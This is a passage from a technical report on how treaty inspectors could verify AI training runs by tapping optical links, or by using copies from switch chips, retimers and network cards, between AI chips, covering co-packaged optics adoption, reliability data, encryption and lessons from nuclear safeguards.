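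Reflections are a bigger problem on a two-way fiber than on a one-way fiber. If a connector reflects a little of the outgoing light, that light reaches the receiver at the same end and the monitor leg for the opposite direction. A filter can separate the reflected light from the real signal only if the two directions use different wavelengths. Evertiq's *GF accelerates adoption of co-packaged optics for AI data centers* describes an OCI-compatible platform that combines wide and narrow wavelength spacing to send data both ways, which would fit a design with a separate band for each direction.

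### Several wavelengths on one fiber

When a fiber carries several wavelengths, the number of splitters depends on the number of fibers, while the number of receivers depends on the number of lanes. The table compares four kinds of link and uses APNIC's inference that Broadcom's Bailly sends four wavelengths through each fiber.

| Link | Data in one fiber | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Q3450 | one 200 Gb/s lane, one way | one receiver |
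| Broadcom Bailly | four 100 Gb/s lanes, one way | a wavelength filter and four receivers |
| OCI version 1.0 | four lanes of about 50 Gb/s each way | a four-ended splitter, wavelength filters and eight receivers |
| Google's two-way links | the same wavelength both ways | a four-ended splitter and very low reflections |

Harris, in *Wide and Parallel Wins*, describes the OCI specification as dense wavelength multiplexing around 1300 nanometers, with tiny ring modulators and an external laser. Because the wavelengths in each fiber are close together, the inspector's filters would have to be narrow and stay aligned with the lasers as temperatures change. The filters would also absorb some of the light that the splitter diverts.

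On the other hand, OCI's signal is much easier to read than the signals on current scale-out links. It has two brightness levels instead of four, so the gap between levels is three times as large for the same signal strength. At the same error rate, a receiver can tolerate three times as much noise or work with a third of the light, a gain of 4.8 dB. The symbol rate, 53 gigabaud, is also half that of a 200 Gb/s lane with four levels.

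The 56-gigabaud receiver that Cankaya cites needs −9.7 dBm with four signal levels, so it would need about −14.5 dBm with two. A 90/10 splitter reduces the monitor's signal by 10.3 dB, so the transmitter would have to supply −4.2 dBm, or about 0.4 milliwatts, on each wavelength, plus whatever the filters lose. With the same splitter on a 200 Gb/s lane with four levels, the transmitter would have to supply +5.5 dBm, or about 3.5 milliwatts. OCI links could need more light than this calculation suggests if they use weaker error correction to save time, because the receiver would then have to make fewer errors.

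The live leg could be the tighter constraint because OCI's loss budget between the two front panels must also cover any fiber shuffles and optical switches.

### Google's links between TPUs

Google's TPUs (tensor processing units, its own AI chips) already use a scale-up network that sends light both ways over the same fiber. Cankaya describes these links as particularly unsuited to passive taps. Both directions use the same wavelength, so each end needs a circulator, which directs outgoing light into the fiber and incoming light to the receiver but loses a lot of light in the process.

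The links also pass through optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fiber to another without turning it into an electrical signal. Google's version uses tiny movable mirrors. These switches use up a large part of the link budget too. Two-way fibers halve the number of switch ports Google needs, so replacing them with ordinary fiber pairs to help an inspector would double that number.

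A splitter with four open ends weakens part of this objection, because it separates the two directions without another circulator. It still takes light from a link that has little to spare. Its connectors could also add reflections that the link cannot filter out, though splicing the splitter in would avoid most of them. Even a 95/5 splitter may not fit, depending on how much more loss the link can tolerate after the circulators and switches, and Cankaya gives no figure for that. Google's links show, at least, that fiber between AI chips can be difficult to tap even where an inspector can reach it.

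### Fiber between racks and fiber inside them

An inspector can reach the fibers in NVIDIA's NVL576 design and in Huawei's system because they run between racks. Other designs would put fiber inside the rack. In October 2026 Lightmatter (2026) showed a prototype tray with four AI chips. The tray's optical connectors join automatically when a technician slides it into place, and the company says this removes the copper connections altogether.

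Fiber behind such a tray is less useful to an inspector than a cable between racks. It sits at the back of a closed rack with little space for splitters, and a technician cannot unplug a single fiber because the whole tray connects at once. The prototype also uses dust-resistant connectors, and Meta's estimates for optical backplanes with such connectors leave almost no margin for a splitter.

Fiber inside a rack is better than copper for an inspector. The rack's manufacturer could build splitters into the fiber assembly, whereas a copper tap needs an active chip in every link. But the manufacturer would have to include the splitters when designing the rack, and NVIDIA's optics on the AI chip itself are not due before 2028.

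### More of the training run inside one group

As scale-up groups grow, less traffic crosses the scale-out network, where passive taps work best today. Chips that share the work on a single layer of a model exchange data constantly and usually belong to the same group. Groups that each train their own copy of the model mainly exchange gradients. Zuo and colleagues report that the most bandwidth-intensive communication on Huawei's system stays largely inside the 384-chip group. They suggest the ordinary data center network could carry the rest, which would make a separate scale-out network unnecessary.

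A simple calculation shows how quickly the visible traffic could shrink. Suppose 10,368 chips train a model together and each group holds one full copy of it. After each step, every group adds up its own gradients and exchanges the result with the others. If a full set of gradients has size S and there are G groups, a standard method that passes the data around a ring sends

2 × (G − 1) × S

across the scale-out network. With groups of 72 chips, G is 144 and the total is 286 S. With groups of 576, G is 18 and the total is 34 S, a reduction of 88 percent. A single group of all 10,368 chips would send no gradients over the scale-out network.

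Google's systems are already close to that limit. Cankaya notes that Google's groups can exceed 9,000 chips, so a whole frontier training run could finish without any of its traffic crossing a tap on the scale-out network.

Huawei also wants larger groups, partly for commercial reasons. Zuo and colleagues simulated customer requests in which each block of chips had to fit inside one group. With an average block of about ten chips, the scheduler could use more than 94 percent of the chips in groups of 384, but less than 91 percent in groups of 224. They also calculated that the switching cost per chip stays nearly constant as a group grows, as long as the group uses every switch port.

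The effect on an inspector depends on how the larger group is wired. Eight separate NVL72 racks exchange gradients over scale-out fiber. In an NVL576, the same racks would exchange them over scale-up fiber, so an inspector could still copy the traffic but would need splitters on a second network with a different optical signal. A Kyber rack holds as many chips as two NVL72 racks and connects them electrically, so traffic between the two halves would no longer cross fiber. If SemiAnalysis is right about Kyber's delay, that traffic will stay on scale-out fiber until at least 2028.

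## How fast the new optics are replacing pluggable modules

Nearly all AI clusters operating in late 2026 still use pluggable modules. The first large cluster with co-packaged switches, which has about 10,000 GPUs, only started production work in November 2026. A treaty that took effect soon would mostly cover these older pluggable networks, but AI companies build new clusters so fast that this could change within a few years.

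### From announcement to production

NVIDIA (2025) announced both of its co-packaged product lines on March 18, 2025. It expected the Quantum-X InfiniBand switches later that year and the Spectrum-X Ethernet switches in 2026. By August, Quantum-X had slipped to early 2026 (Jacobs, *Nvidia turns to silicon photonics to supercharge next-gen AI clusters*).

In June 2026, TechNews' *每機櫃可省 3kW 功耗！Lambda 開箱輝達首款 CPO 交換器* reported that NVIDIA had begun delivering Quantum-X switches to customers such as the cloud company Lambda. The switches were still engineering samples, according to Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, which describes how the two companies used them to work out the cooling, fiber routing and installation procedure.

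Lambda announced the finished network on November 16, 2026. It connects more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec, and Rojas reports that the companies call it the first large deployment to run production AI workloads. Lambda had presented a cluster of the same size at an NVIDIA conference in March, so the two announcements are probably about the same cluster.

Spectrum-X stayed closer to its schedule. At NVIDIA's Taipei conference, the company's networking chief, Gilad Shainer, said select partners were receiving the switches and production capacity would grow in the second half of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. StorageReview then reported full production and named CoreWeave, Lambda, Oracle, Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and Nebius as early adopters. Full production refers to manufacturing, so we can't tell from it how many switches these companies have installed.

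Broadcom's co-packaged chips reached the market earlier. The equipment maker Micas began volume production of a switch with Broadcom's Bailly chip in 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Micas Hits 4 Million Link Flap-Free Hours in Testing* (2025).

### The share of AI networks affected so far

Lambda's planning figures give 216 co-packaged switches for 10,368 GPUs, the largest two-layer network that 144-port switches allow. If the Quebec cluster is about that size, co-packaging eliminated about 60 percent of the modules it would otherwise have needed. With pluggable switches, the network would have used 216 × 72 = 15,552 two-port modules in the switches, plus the 10,368 modules that the servers need in either case.

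Meta's clusters are much larger than Lambda's. Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, said in a talk that the company's cluster designs exceeded 129,000 GPUs, according to Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* (2025). Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) gives Meta's plans for 2025 as more than 1.3 million GPUs. The GPU count of Lambda's cluster is 8 percent of the first figure and 0.8 percent of the second.

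Comparing the number of modules gives a similar result. With double modules in the switches, a two-layer network needs 2.5 modules per GPU and a three-layer network needs 3.5. Meta's 1.3 million GPUs would therefore need 3.3 to 4.6 million modules, and the 15,552 that Lambda avoided are less than half a percent of that. This is a rough estimate, since many of Meta's GPUs are older and use different networks.

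Patel and colleagues write that suppliers of co-packaged optics across the industry would have to ship tens of millions of optical endpoints to meet demand for NVIDIA's 2027 generation of chips. Lambda's 216 switches, by comparison, have 31,104 ports in total. Unless large operators have installed many more such switches without announcing it, co-packaged optics probably serves well under one percent of the world's AI chips.

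Linear modules are harder to count because they fit into ordinary switches. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that these modules had not yet been widely adopted, although their research firm's estimate for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 implies that each of those systems uses thousands of them.

### Chinese operators

Publications by Chinese companies point toward linear modules rather than co-packaged switches. Besides Huawei's system, the evidence includes ByteDance's tests with the Chinese equipment maker Ruijie, which ended with a recommendation to put single-mode linear modules into production. StorageReview names no Chinese company among the early adopters of NVIDIA's co-packaged Ethernet switches. Huawei and ByteDance are both large, but two companies are too few to establish a national pattern.

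Chinese manufacturers have a stake in both designs. TFC Communication builds laser subassemblies for NVIDIA's co-packaged switches. NVIDIA named Innolight and Eoptolink among the companies supporting pluggable modules, which it expected to continue alongside its own optics.

If this difference persists, inspectors would lose the replaceable module in American switches and the clean optical signal in Chinese ones. Negotiators would have to agree on access that gives both sides comparable evidence.

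### What the power savings are worth

Lambda calculates that a co-packaged switch uses 3.95 kilowatts instead of 7.0, so 216 of them save 658 kilowatts, enough to power 470 more GPUs at 1,400 watts each.

That is optimistic, because each GPU also needs power for its share of the server and the network. Patel and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs uses 435 megawatts, or about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 658 kilowatts would support only about 300 more GPUs.

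Lambda's figure for the power saved per switch also looks high. Meta found that co-packaged optics used about 10 watts less per 800 Gb/s than pluggable optics, which comes to 1.4 kilowatts for 144 ports, less than half of Lambda's figure. Meta tested slower lanes on a different product, so the saving on NVIDIA's switch could well be larger. With Meta's number, the gain would be about 140 GPUs, a little over one percent of the cluster.

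### Meta's reliability study

A broken link can stop a training job on thousands of chips, so operators may care more about reliability than power. *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*, a press release in Photonics Online, claims "up to 15x higher reliability" but gives no failure counts. NVIDIA advertised a tenfold improvement in 2025. The release also reports that in Lambda's own benchmarks, the co-packaged optics ran at a median of 36°C instead of 51°C, and delay was 3.8 to 10.1 percent lower with the same throughput.

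Meta's study of Broadcom's Bailly switch is better evidence, although Broadcom collaborated on it. Siamak Amiralizadeh presented the paper at the optics conference ECOC in September 2025 (Broadcom, 2025). Meta ran 15 switches at high temperature in a laboratory and saw no failed links or link flaps (brief interruptions of a connection) in the first million hours.

At the conference, Meta extended the results to 15 million port-hours. Each switch counts as 128 ports of 400 Gb/s, so Patel and colleagues calculate that the 15 switches ran for about 325 days. The mean time between failures was 2.6 million port-hours, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for comparable pluggable modules. Alduino describes this as roughly a fivefold improvement, which is right for the lower pluggable figure, but the improvement over the higher one is 2.6-fold.

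If Meta calculated the mean in the usual way, 15 million hours at 2.6 million hours per failure works out to about six failures. With so few failures, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the mean would run from about 1.1 to 6.8 million hours, and the low end is barely better than the best figure for pluggable modules. By March 2026, Meta had collected more than 50 million device-hours in a second phase. Alduino said that co-packaged optics still appeared more reliable, but that the data was evolving.

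The reliability of a whole network would improve less than that of its switches, because the servers keep their pluggable modules. If Meta's figures apply to every 400 Gb/s of port capacity in a cluster like Lambda's, with 550,000 hours between failures for the pluggable modules, some optical port would fail about every 7 hours when both ends of every link use modules. With co-packaged switches, a port would fail about every 16 hours, and the modules in the servers would cause most of those failures. The time between failures would increase by a factor of 2.4 for the whole network, compared with 5 for the switches alone.

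Lambda writes that a data center with 128,000 GPUs needs about 655,000 pluggable modules and that co-packaged optics removes "that component class entirely". That count fits a three-layer network with five switch ports per GPU and one module per port. It doesn't include the modules in the servers, and using modules that each serve two ports would halve it.

*VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) makes a far larger claim, that Meta's improvement and fewer link flaps together cut the cost of training by about half. Link failures and restarts would have to waste at least half of that cost for this to be true, and neither Meta's study nor Lambda's benchmarks show waste close to that level.

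### Repairs and dependence on one vendor

A technician can replace a pluggable module in seconds, but a failure inside a co-packaged switch can mean removing the whole switch and opening it, as ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* points out. *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* (2026) describes this as a shift from failures of single links or modules to failures of a package or system. Co-packaged optics can therefore cause more disruption even with fewer failures, if each failure disables more ports.

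It isn't clear how often failures occur that a technician cannot repair on site. Patel and colleagues quote a rate of 0.06 percent for these failures, each of which would take out 64 ports of 800 Gb/s. Alduino said that Meta had seen none in 15 million hours. Both could be right if the 0.06 percent is a projection, since 15 switches are far too few to measure a rate that low.

Buyers also worry about becoming dependent on one supplier. In Lightwave's *Co-Packaged Optics and the AI data center* (2026), the research firm CIR expects the largest operators to accept this if performance justifies it, because they have bargaining power and their own engineers. Smaller operators want interchangeable parts and simple repairs. CIR also writes that the largest operators no longer ask whether to deploy co-packaged optics, only how quickly they can industrialize the technology. But Alduino, who works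 for one of them, said in the same month that the industry has largely shown it can build these systems, and that whether it should is still an open question.

The financial case for co-packaged optics in the scale-out network is weak in Patel and colleagues' model. The table gives their estimated savings when a cluster of GB300 chips moves from a three-layer network with ordinary modules to co-packaged optics.

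| Saving | Still three layers | Reduced to two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Network cost | 31% | 46% |
| Total cluster cost | 3% | up to 7% |
| Network power | 23% | 48% |
| Total cluster power | 2% | 4% |

The savings are a smaller share of the whole cluster's cost and power, most of which comes from servers. The switch vendor's profit margin also reduces what the buyer saves. Patel and colleagues estimate that the optical engines and lasers in a Q3450 cost $35,000 to $40,000 to make, while 72 generic modules for the pluggable version cost a buyer about $72,000. If the vendor adds a gross margin of 60 percent, the buyer pays $80,000 to $90,000 for the optical engines alone. Buyers who pay NVIDIA's higher prices for modules save more by switching, and the table shows their case.

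### XPO, a denser pluggable module

Makers of pluggable modules have responded with XPO (eXtra-dense Pluggable Optics). *Scaling AI Data Centers with XPO Optics* (Priyadarshi, Bechtolsheim and colleagues, Optics & Photonics News, 2026) describes it as a liquid-cooled module that a technician can replace while the switch is running. More than 150 organizations belong to the group behind it.

XPO is mainly a response to the lack of space on the front panel. One rack unit has room for 32 conventional modules of 1.6 Tb/s, or 51.2 Tb/s in total, so a 204.8 Tb/s switch needs four units. XPO is supposed to fit up to four times as much bandwidth into the same space, which would let such a switch fit in one unit. This weakens the argument that the fastest switches need co-packaged optics because modules no longer fit.

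XPO is a module format that can accommodate a range of optical interfaces, not only linear ones, so an inspector who knows that a switch uses XPO would still not know whether its modules contain retimers. Linear versions are likely because Bechtolsheim has long supported linear optics. The modules would be replaceable with or without retimers.

NVIDIA has not committed to one design either. The CODEW's *Networking Watch* (2026) reports that NVIDIA and Cisco are backing a new pluggable format, while Broadcom is promoting co-packaged optics.

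### Forecasts for 2027 to 2035

The research firm TrendForce expects shipments of co-packaged switches to grow strongly in 2027 and 2028, but it named three bottlenecks in a July 2026 analysis, according to 聯合新聞網's *CPO交換器正式跨入量產 輝達、博通小量出貨但三大瓶頸浮現*. Few suppliers can make optical engines with consistently good yields, silicon photonics factories take a long time to expand, and the switches compete with AI chips for advanced packaging. Several optics suppliers say their order books are full into 2027 and expect shortages until at least 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達點火 開啟AI矽光時代*.

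CIR is more cautious about use. It calls co-packaged optics "a plaything for hyperscale AI clusters" until 2028. It expects the largest clusters to depend on the technology between 2029 and 2032, and meaningful adoption by other operators between 2032 and 2035. It also says that smaller AI models or continued use of copper could limit the technology to a niche.

Patel and colleagues expect only limited adoption in scale-out networks in the near term. They doubt suppliers will be ready for the chips NVIDIA plans for 2027, and think wide use is more likely to come with the following generation, Feynman, mostly in scale-up networks.

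These forecasts are compatible because shipments can multiply from a very small base without changing most networks. If the forecasts are roughly right, pluggable modules will remain the most common optics in AI clusters until at least 2028. The largest new clusters could mostly use co-packaged optics by the early 2030s.

Older equipment could quickly become less important once operators change what they buy. According to Converge Digest, Meta's capital spending was about $35 billion in 2024 and $70 billion in 2025, and will exceed $115 billion in 2026. More than half of the three-year total falls in 2026. Much of that money pays for buildings and power. But if network spending grows at a similar rate, a company that chose co-packaged switches for all its new clusters could have them in about half of its recent capacity within a year or two. The rest would still use pluggable modules, so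 an inspector would need methods for both.

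## Copying traffic inside chips that the inspected party controls

Some links between AI chips have no fiber that an inspector can tap. They may run over copper inside a rack, have too little light to spare for a splitter, or use fiber behind a tray in a closed cabinet. A copy of the traffic then has to come from a chip on the path, and the inspected party operates almost all of those chips. Four kinds of chip could supply the copy.

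| Source of the copy | Traffic it can copy | Delay on live traffic | Who has to cooperate | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch chip with a monitoring port | a sample of the packets that cross the switch | none | switch chip vendor | at least a year before manufacturing |
| Retimer with an added output | everything on one link | about 60 nanoseconds, probably more at 200 Gb/s per lane | retimer vendor | at least a year before manufacturing |
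| Network card | everything the card sends and receives | little, if the copying runs beside the live path | card vendor | probably the shortest, if new firmware is enough |
| Optical engine with added fibers | every lane of the engine | none | engine and switch vendors | long, because it needs a new photonic chip and package |

Cankaya gives the lead times for the switch chip and the retimer, but those for the network card and the optical engine are inferences from how the parts work.

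### Switch chips, retimers and network cards

A switch chip built for inspection would copy some packets from its internal digital circuits to a monitoring port. Cankaya compares the extra circuitry to the test circuits that chipmakers routinely include. Such a chip is the only one of the four options that would cover the copper scale-up network in NVIDIA's racks without a new device on every cable, because that traffic passes through scale-up switches.

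The chip could copy only a sample of its traffic. Each of the four chips in NVIDIA's Q3450 handles 28.8 Tb/s, so an 800 Gb/s monitoring port could carry 2.8 percent of one chip's traffic. Copying everything would take as many monitoring ports as live ones. The chip therefore has to choose which packets to copy, and the inspector has to trust that choice as well as the copies. The inspector could send the chip random numbers to determine the choice, so that the operator couldn't know in advance which packets would be copied, but the inspector would still have to trust the chip to use those numbers.

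Retimers for the newest lanes are only now reaching the market. Cankaya cites one from Credo that was due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026. Co-packaged switches have no retimer to copy traffic from, but the servers connected to them still have pluggable modules. Cankaya mentions a more speculative device for that end of the link, a retimer built as an adapter between the module and its socket.

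One advantage he doesn't discuss is that the inspector could supply the adapter. The copy would then not depend on the operator's chip, but the operator would have to accept the inspector's chip in the live path. The adapter's 60-nanosecond delay would also cancel most or all of the time that a linear module saves.

The network card has the most readable data, because it handles messages as the server's software produced them, but scale-up traffic never reaches it. Under Cankaya's plan, the monitoring hardware would send the inspector only hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if the data changes at all. The operator would keep the data and have to produce it if the inspector challenged a hash.

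Hashing traffic at full speed could add about 5 percent to the price of an AI system, roughly the most Cankaya considers acceptable. He estimates that hashing 400 Gb/s takes less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture, and cautiously assumes that each FPGA costs $5,000. His example unit has 256 AI chips and costs about $12 million. If each AI chip has one 400 Gb/s network card, hashing both directions takes up to half an FPGA per card, or up to $640,000 for the unit. Hashing circuits inside the card's own chip would cost less, but only the vendor could add them.

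Governments already trust some network cards with secrets. Cankaya describes one from the German company Infodas, built around an FPGA that gets its final configuration in a secure facility after manufacture, so a dishonest chip factory wouldn't know which circuit to sabotage. Germany, the EU and NATO have approved the card for data classified as SECRET. But these buyers all want the card to be trustworthy, unlike an inspected party with something to hide.

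### Light diverted inside the optical engine

Photonic chips often contain monitor couplers, which send a small share of the light to a photodetector so that a control circuit can keep the laser and modulator at the right settings. The photodetector turns this light into an electrical current inside the package. The control circuit usually needs only the slow changes in that current, not the individual symbols. Existing monitor couplers therefore don't give an inspector a copy of the traffic.

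The patent *Optical modulator control system for interconnect transceivers* describes an electronic switch that can send the signal from monitoring the modulated light either to the transceiver's main electronics, which use it to find good operating settings, or to the controller, which uses it to adjust the laser in real time. Some network devices can also loop a port's outgoing light back to its own receiver for testing. In both cases the light ends up in the operator's electronics, so it would be no better for an inspector than a copy from the switch chip.

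Diverted light can also leave the chip. The research transmitter in *Integrated Kerr frequency comb-driven silicon photonic transmitter* (2021) needs one fiber in and one fiber out for data, but it has six more optical ports that tap the circuit at different points. The researchers used them to align the chip's filters and modulators. Light from a port after a modulator carries the data, so an inspector's receiver could in principle read it. The light would be weak, because a 10 percent tap reduces the signal by 10 dB and the chip-to-fiber connection reduced it by about another 2.5 dB on this chip.

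A commercial engine would have to divert more than 10 percent of its light. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026) models a co-packaged lane at 256 Gb/s with the kind of ring modulator NVIDIA uses. The signal leaves the engine at +0.3 dBm and reaches the far receiver with 2.5 dB to spare. The 112 GBaud receiver that Cankaya cites needs −4.8 dBm, so an unamplified copy would take 31 percent of the light. The live signal would lose 1.6 dB and keep 0.9 dB of its margin. This estimate is optimistic because the modeled lane runs at 128 GBaud, faster than the cited receiver, and the margin is meant to absorb aging and manufacturing variation.

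Carrying the copies out of the switch would also take a lot of fiber. Each engine in the Q3450 has 16 data fibers and would need 16 more to copy every lane in both directions. The 72 engines together would need 1,152 more fibers and a second set of 144 connectors on the front panel. A selector in each engine could reduce the number of extra fibers by copying one lane at a time.

The components for a selector exist. *Design Considerations for Phase Modulation in Testable Photonic Systems and Co-packaged Optics* (2026) examines small rings that help find faults in photonic circuits. A ring diverts light only at its resonant wavelength, so shifting that wavelength with heat or a voltage turns the diversion on or off. In a treaty, it would matter who controls this setting, because if the operator's electronics tuned the ring, the operator could turn off the copy.

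Unlike the other in-chip options, a fixed coupler that led straight to the inspector's fiber would carry a copy that no digital circuit could change without also changing the live signal. It would work like an ordinary splitter that the vendor had put in the package. But nobody could check it by eye, and the light it diverted would still come out of the same link budget. It would mainly be useful in machines whose external fibers are out of reach.

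### Whether a chip's copy is only a declaration

With the switch chip, the standard retimer and the network card, the inspector receives what a chip in the operator's data center chose to output. The case against relying on such copies has three premises:

1. The inspected party operates the chip that makes the copy.
2. The inspector can't see the original traffic and compare the two.
3. The chip is too complex for anyone to inspect fully.

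If all of this is true, the copy is a declaration by the inspected party and not an observation by the inspector.

A chip's operator controls its settings and usually its firmware, but the vendor designs its circuits. If the United States inspected a Chinese data center full of NVIDIA switches, it might trust the chips' design more than the Chinese operator did. But American data centers mostly buy from American vendors, and Huawei sells its own system in China. In these cases the operator and the vendor answer to the same government, and a rival's inspectors would have to assume the two could work together.

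The inspector can partly check the copy by comparing it with other evidence. A packet between two servers passes through the sending card, one or more switches and the receiving card, and each could supply a copy. The inspector can also have the declared computation rerun and compare the results with the copied traffic. Cankaya points out that gradients and other intermediate results contain so many numbers that they are effectively unique to one computation. An operator would struggle to pass off an invented gradient as the product of a declared training run.

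An inspector cannot repeat a computation if its traffic is missing from the copy. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of AI chips are compliant, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Copies from the operator's chips can help a lot with the first task, because repeating the computation would reveal an error. For the second task, the inspector has to trust that the chip copied everything, and would need other evidence, such as power meter readings that show whether the AI chips used more electricity than the declared work explains.

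The premise about complexity has the most support. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only its doping, the trace elements that determine how silicon conducts. The layout stayed the same, so the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. He also quotes a review of nuclear arms control research that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem the more modest goal of checking whether a scanned chip layout matches its design files.

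Inspecting only the small copying circuit is not enough if the rest of the chip determines which packets reach it. A vendor could address this by placing the circuit directly before the chip's outputs, where all outgoing data has to pass it. The inspector would then have to confirm the position and wiring of a few blocks instead of understanding the whole switch chip. A laboratory could do this by taking apart a random sample of chips, but the installed chips would be others from the same batch that had not been taken apart.

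The copy is therefore no better than a declaration as evidence that nothing was left out, but it is stronger evidence in other respects. An ordinary declaration is made after the fact, while a signed copy exists from the moment the traffic passes, before the operator knows which part the inspector will question. To cheat, the operator would already need to have a false version consistent with every other copy and with any repeated computation.

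### Seals, attestation and a second supplier

Tamper-evident enclosures can show whether someone has altered a chip since the inspector approved it. They make it harder for the operator to interfere with the chip, but they can't reveal a hidden function that was in it from the start.

With vendor attestation, each chip uses a secret key installed by the vendor to sign a statement of which firmware it is running. An inspector could use these statements to confirm that thousands of network cards all run the agreed copying program. This depends on the vendor being honest and protecting the keys, and Cankaya doubts that rival states would accept that. Baker and colleagues think security features built into AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, but they too list untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges and warn that insecure chips may need replacing.

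Another approach is to use cards from one company and switches from another, so that a hidden function in one product would produce copies that don't match the other's. This protects well against a dishonest vendor, but less well against a dishonest operator, who configures both products. Many clusters would also have to change one supplier, because NVIDIA sells both cards and switches.

Cankaya's design for boundary traffic is a stronger version of this idea, in which each side's chips check the other's. It works because optical splitters give both sides' chips the same signal. Inside a switch package, a second chip can receive the signal only if the first chip passes it on, so the inspector must again trust the first chip.

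### Checking chip copies against tapped fibers

The inspector could tap fibers to check whether the chips' copies match the actual traffic. The two methods complement each other because a chip can keep a continuous log, while the inspector can realistically read only a few fibers at a time.

In a simple version, every network card hashes each packet it sends, signs the hash together with the time and adds it to a log. A sealed device belonging to the inspector picks a tapped fiber at random, records a short burst of traffic and keeps the choice secret. After the cards have submitted their log for that period, the inspector looks for the recorded packets in it. A recorded packet that isn't in the log is evidence of an omission.

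Suppose that a fraction p of the traffic is missing from the log, and that the inspector checks n independently chosen moments on random fibers. The chance of finding at least one omission is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one part in a thousand of the traffic is missing, checking 3,000 samples gives a 95 percent chance of finding an omission. At one sample per second, this takes 50 minutes. If one part in 100,000 is missing, the same chance requires 300,000 samples, or about three and a half days. The samples have to come from different fibers and times, because thousands of consecutive packets from a link with nothing missing would not reveal omissions on other links.

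The choice of fiber has to stay secret until the log is complete, but in Cankaya's design the operator can see everything the inspector's device sends out. If the device sent its hashes immediately, the operator could work out which fiber it was reading and correct the log for that fiber. The device would therefore have to store the hashes and send them after the log is complete.

A treaty could save money by requiring splitters on only a few fibers, but the operator would know which ones, because a splitter visibly changes the cabling and lowers the received power that the operator's modules report. The operator could then keep accurate logs for the tapped fibers and false ones for the rest. Cankaya's design avoids this by putting splitters on every scale-out link and running their outputs to an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen link at a time to the inspector's electronics.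 Sharing the electronics keeps most of the savings, but every link loses some light.

The two copies also have to match exactly, since a single different bit produces a different hash. Packet headers can change on the way through the network, and operators don't normally keep them. Cankaya suggests hashing only the contents, or storing the headers as well, which would roughly triple the storage the inspector needs. Transmission errors are easier to handle, because error correction repairs most of them and usually flags the blocks it cannot repair. The inspector can discard the flagged blocks instead of reporting a violation.

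None of this covers copper links. Confirming that a company's network cards keep accurate logs on fiber doesn't show that its scale-up switches can be trusted. The switches are different chips running different firmware, and an operator who knew that nobody could check the copper links would have no reason to treat them the same way. In a rack wired with copper, an inspector can check the chips' copies of traffic only by comparing them with one another and by repeating the computation.

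### Encrypted links

Encryption can make even a perfect copy of the light unreadable. The inspector can still record when data moved and how much, and can hash the encrypted bits, but needs a key to learn what they contain. The data is then readable only in the chips that encrypt and decrypt it. Encryption therefore prevents the inspector from capturing readable data from the fiber, just as losing the tap would, whether the switch has pluggable modules or co-packaged optics.

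Which chips can supply readable copies of the traffic depends on the kind of encryption. If each link has its own key, every switch decrypts the packets and encrypts them again, so a switch chip could still supply readable copies. If only the sender and the final receiver hold the keys, the switches can read only the addresses. Operators have a reason not to encrypt all traffic this second way, since a switch that adds up gradients from many AI chips has to be able to read them.

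Most AI chips don't encrypt their internal links. As of April 2026, Cankaya lists Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, AMD's Instinct, Cerebras and Groq as unencrypted. NVIDIA, the exception, plans to protect CPUs, AI chips and the NVLink connections between them with a shared trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a chip that hides data even from the machine's operator. Performance has held this back. In the Hopper generation, software has to encrypt data in a temporary memory area before it moves between processors, which slows transfers. Cankaya expects efficient encryption of traffic between servers to need at least the Rubin generation.

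An inspector can often wait until a session ends to get its encryption key. Without a TEE, the server normally holds the key, so the operator can store it and disclose it once it no longer protects live traffic. In Cankaya's scheme, the key goes into a secure verification cluster, where both sides can check the traffic without the inspector seeing customers' data. Until then, the encrypted bits can serve as evidence because the inspector already has their hashes.

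Delayed disclosure raises two problems that Cankaya doesn't discuss at length. The operator has to keep keys it would otherwise delete, so a thief who had recorded old traffic could steal the keys and read that traffic. The inspector also needs assurance that the disclosed key is the original one, which the operator could provide by submitting a hash of each key when the session starts.

With a TEE, waiting doesn't help. If the key exists only inside the TEE and disappears after the session, neither the operator nor the chip's manufacturer can recover it. The parties would have to agree on one of these options before the traffic flows:

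- The operator could turn off encryption on the links that the inspector taps.
- An active tap in the middle of the link could decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which adds delay and complexity.
- The verification program could run inside the TEE itself, where both sides would have to trust the chip's vendor.

Cankaya prefers unencrypted links. He argues that customers would still be protected, because taps at the boundary would catch an operator who tried to send customer data out of the building. That holds for theft over the network, but the taps wouldn't stop the operator's staff from reading the data inside the building, which a trusted execution environment (TEE) is partly meant to prevent.

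### How nuclear inspectors use operators' instruments

Nuclear inspectors have long had to decide when to rely on equipment that belongs to the people they inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It prefers to use its own instruments, but highly automated plants need expensive equipment built into the process, and sharing it with the operator is sometimes the only practical option. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), a set of slides for the IAEA and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, lists the conditions for sharing equipment.

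Their starting point is that the IAEA must treat its partner as a potential adversary unless its Director General orders otherwise. This adversary has the resources of a state, knows everything about the equipment except its passwords and secret keys, can practice on a copy and can make exact counterfeits of the enclosure. An agency without proper safeguards could not say whether anyone had ever tampered with the data.

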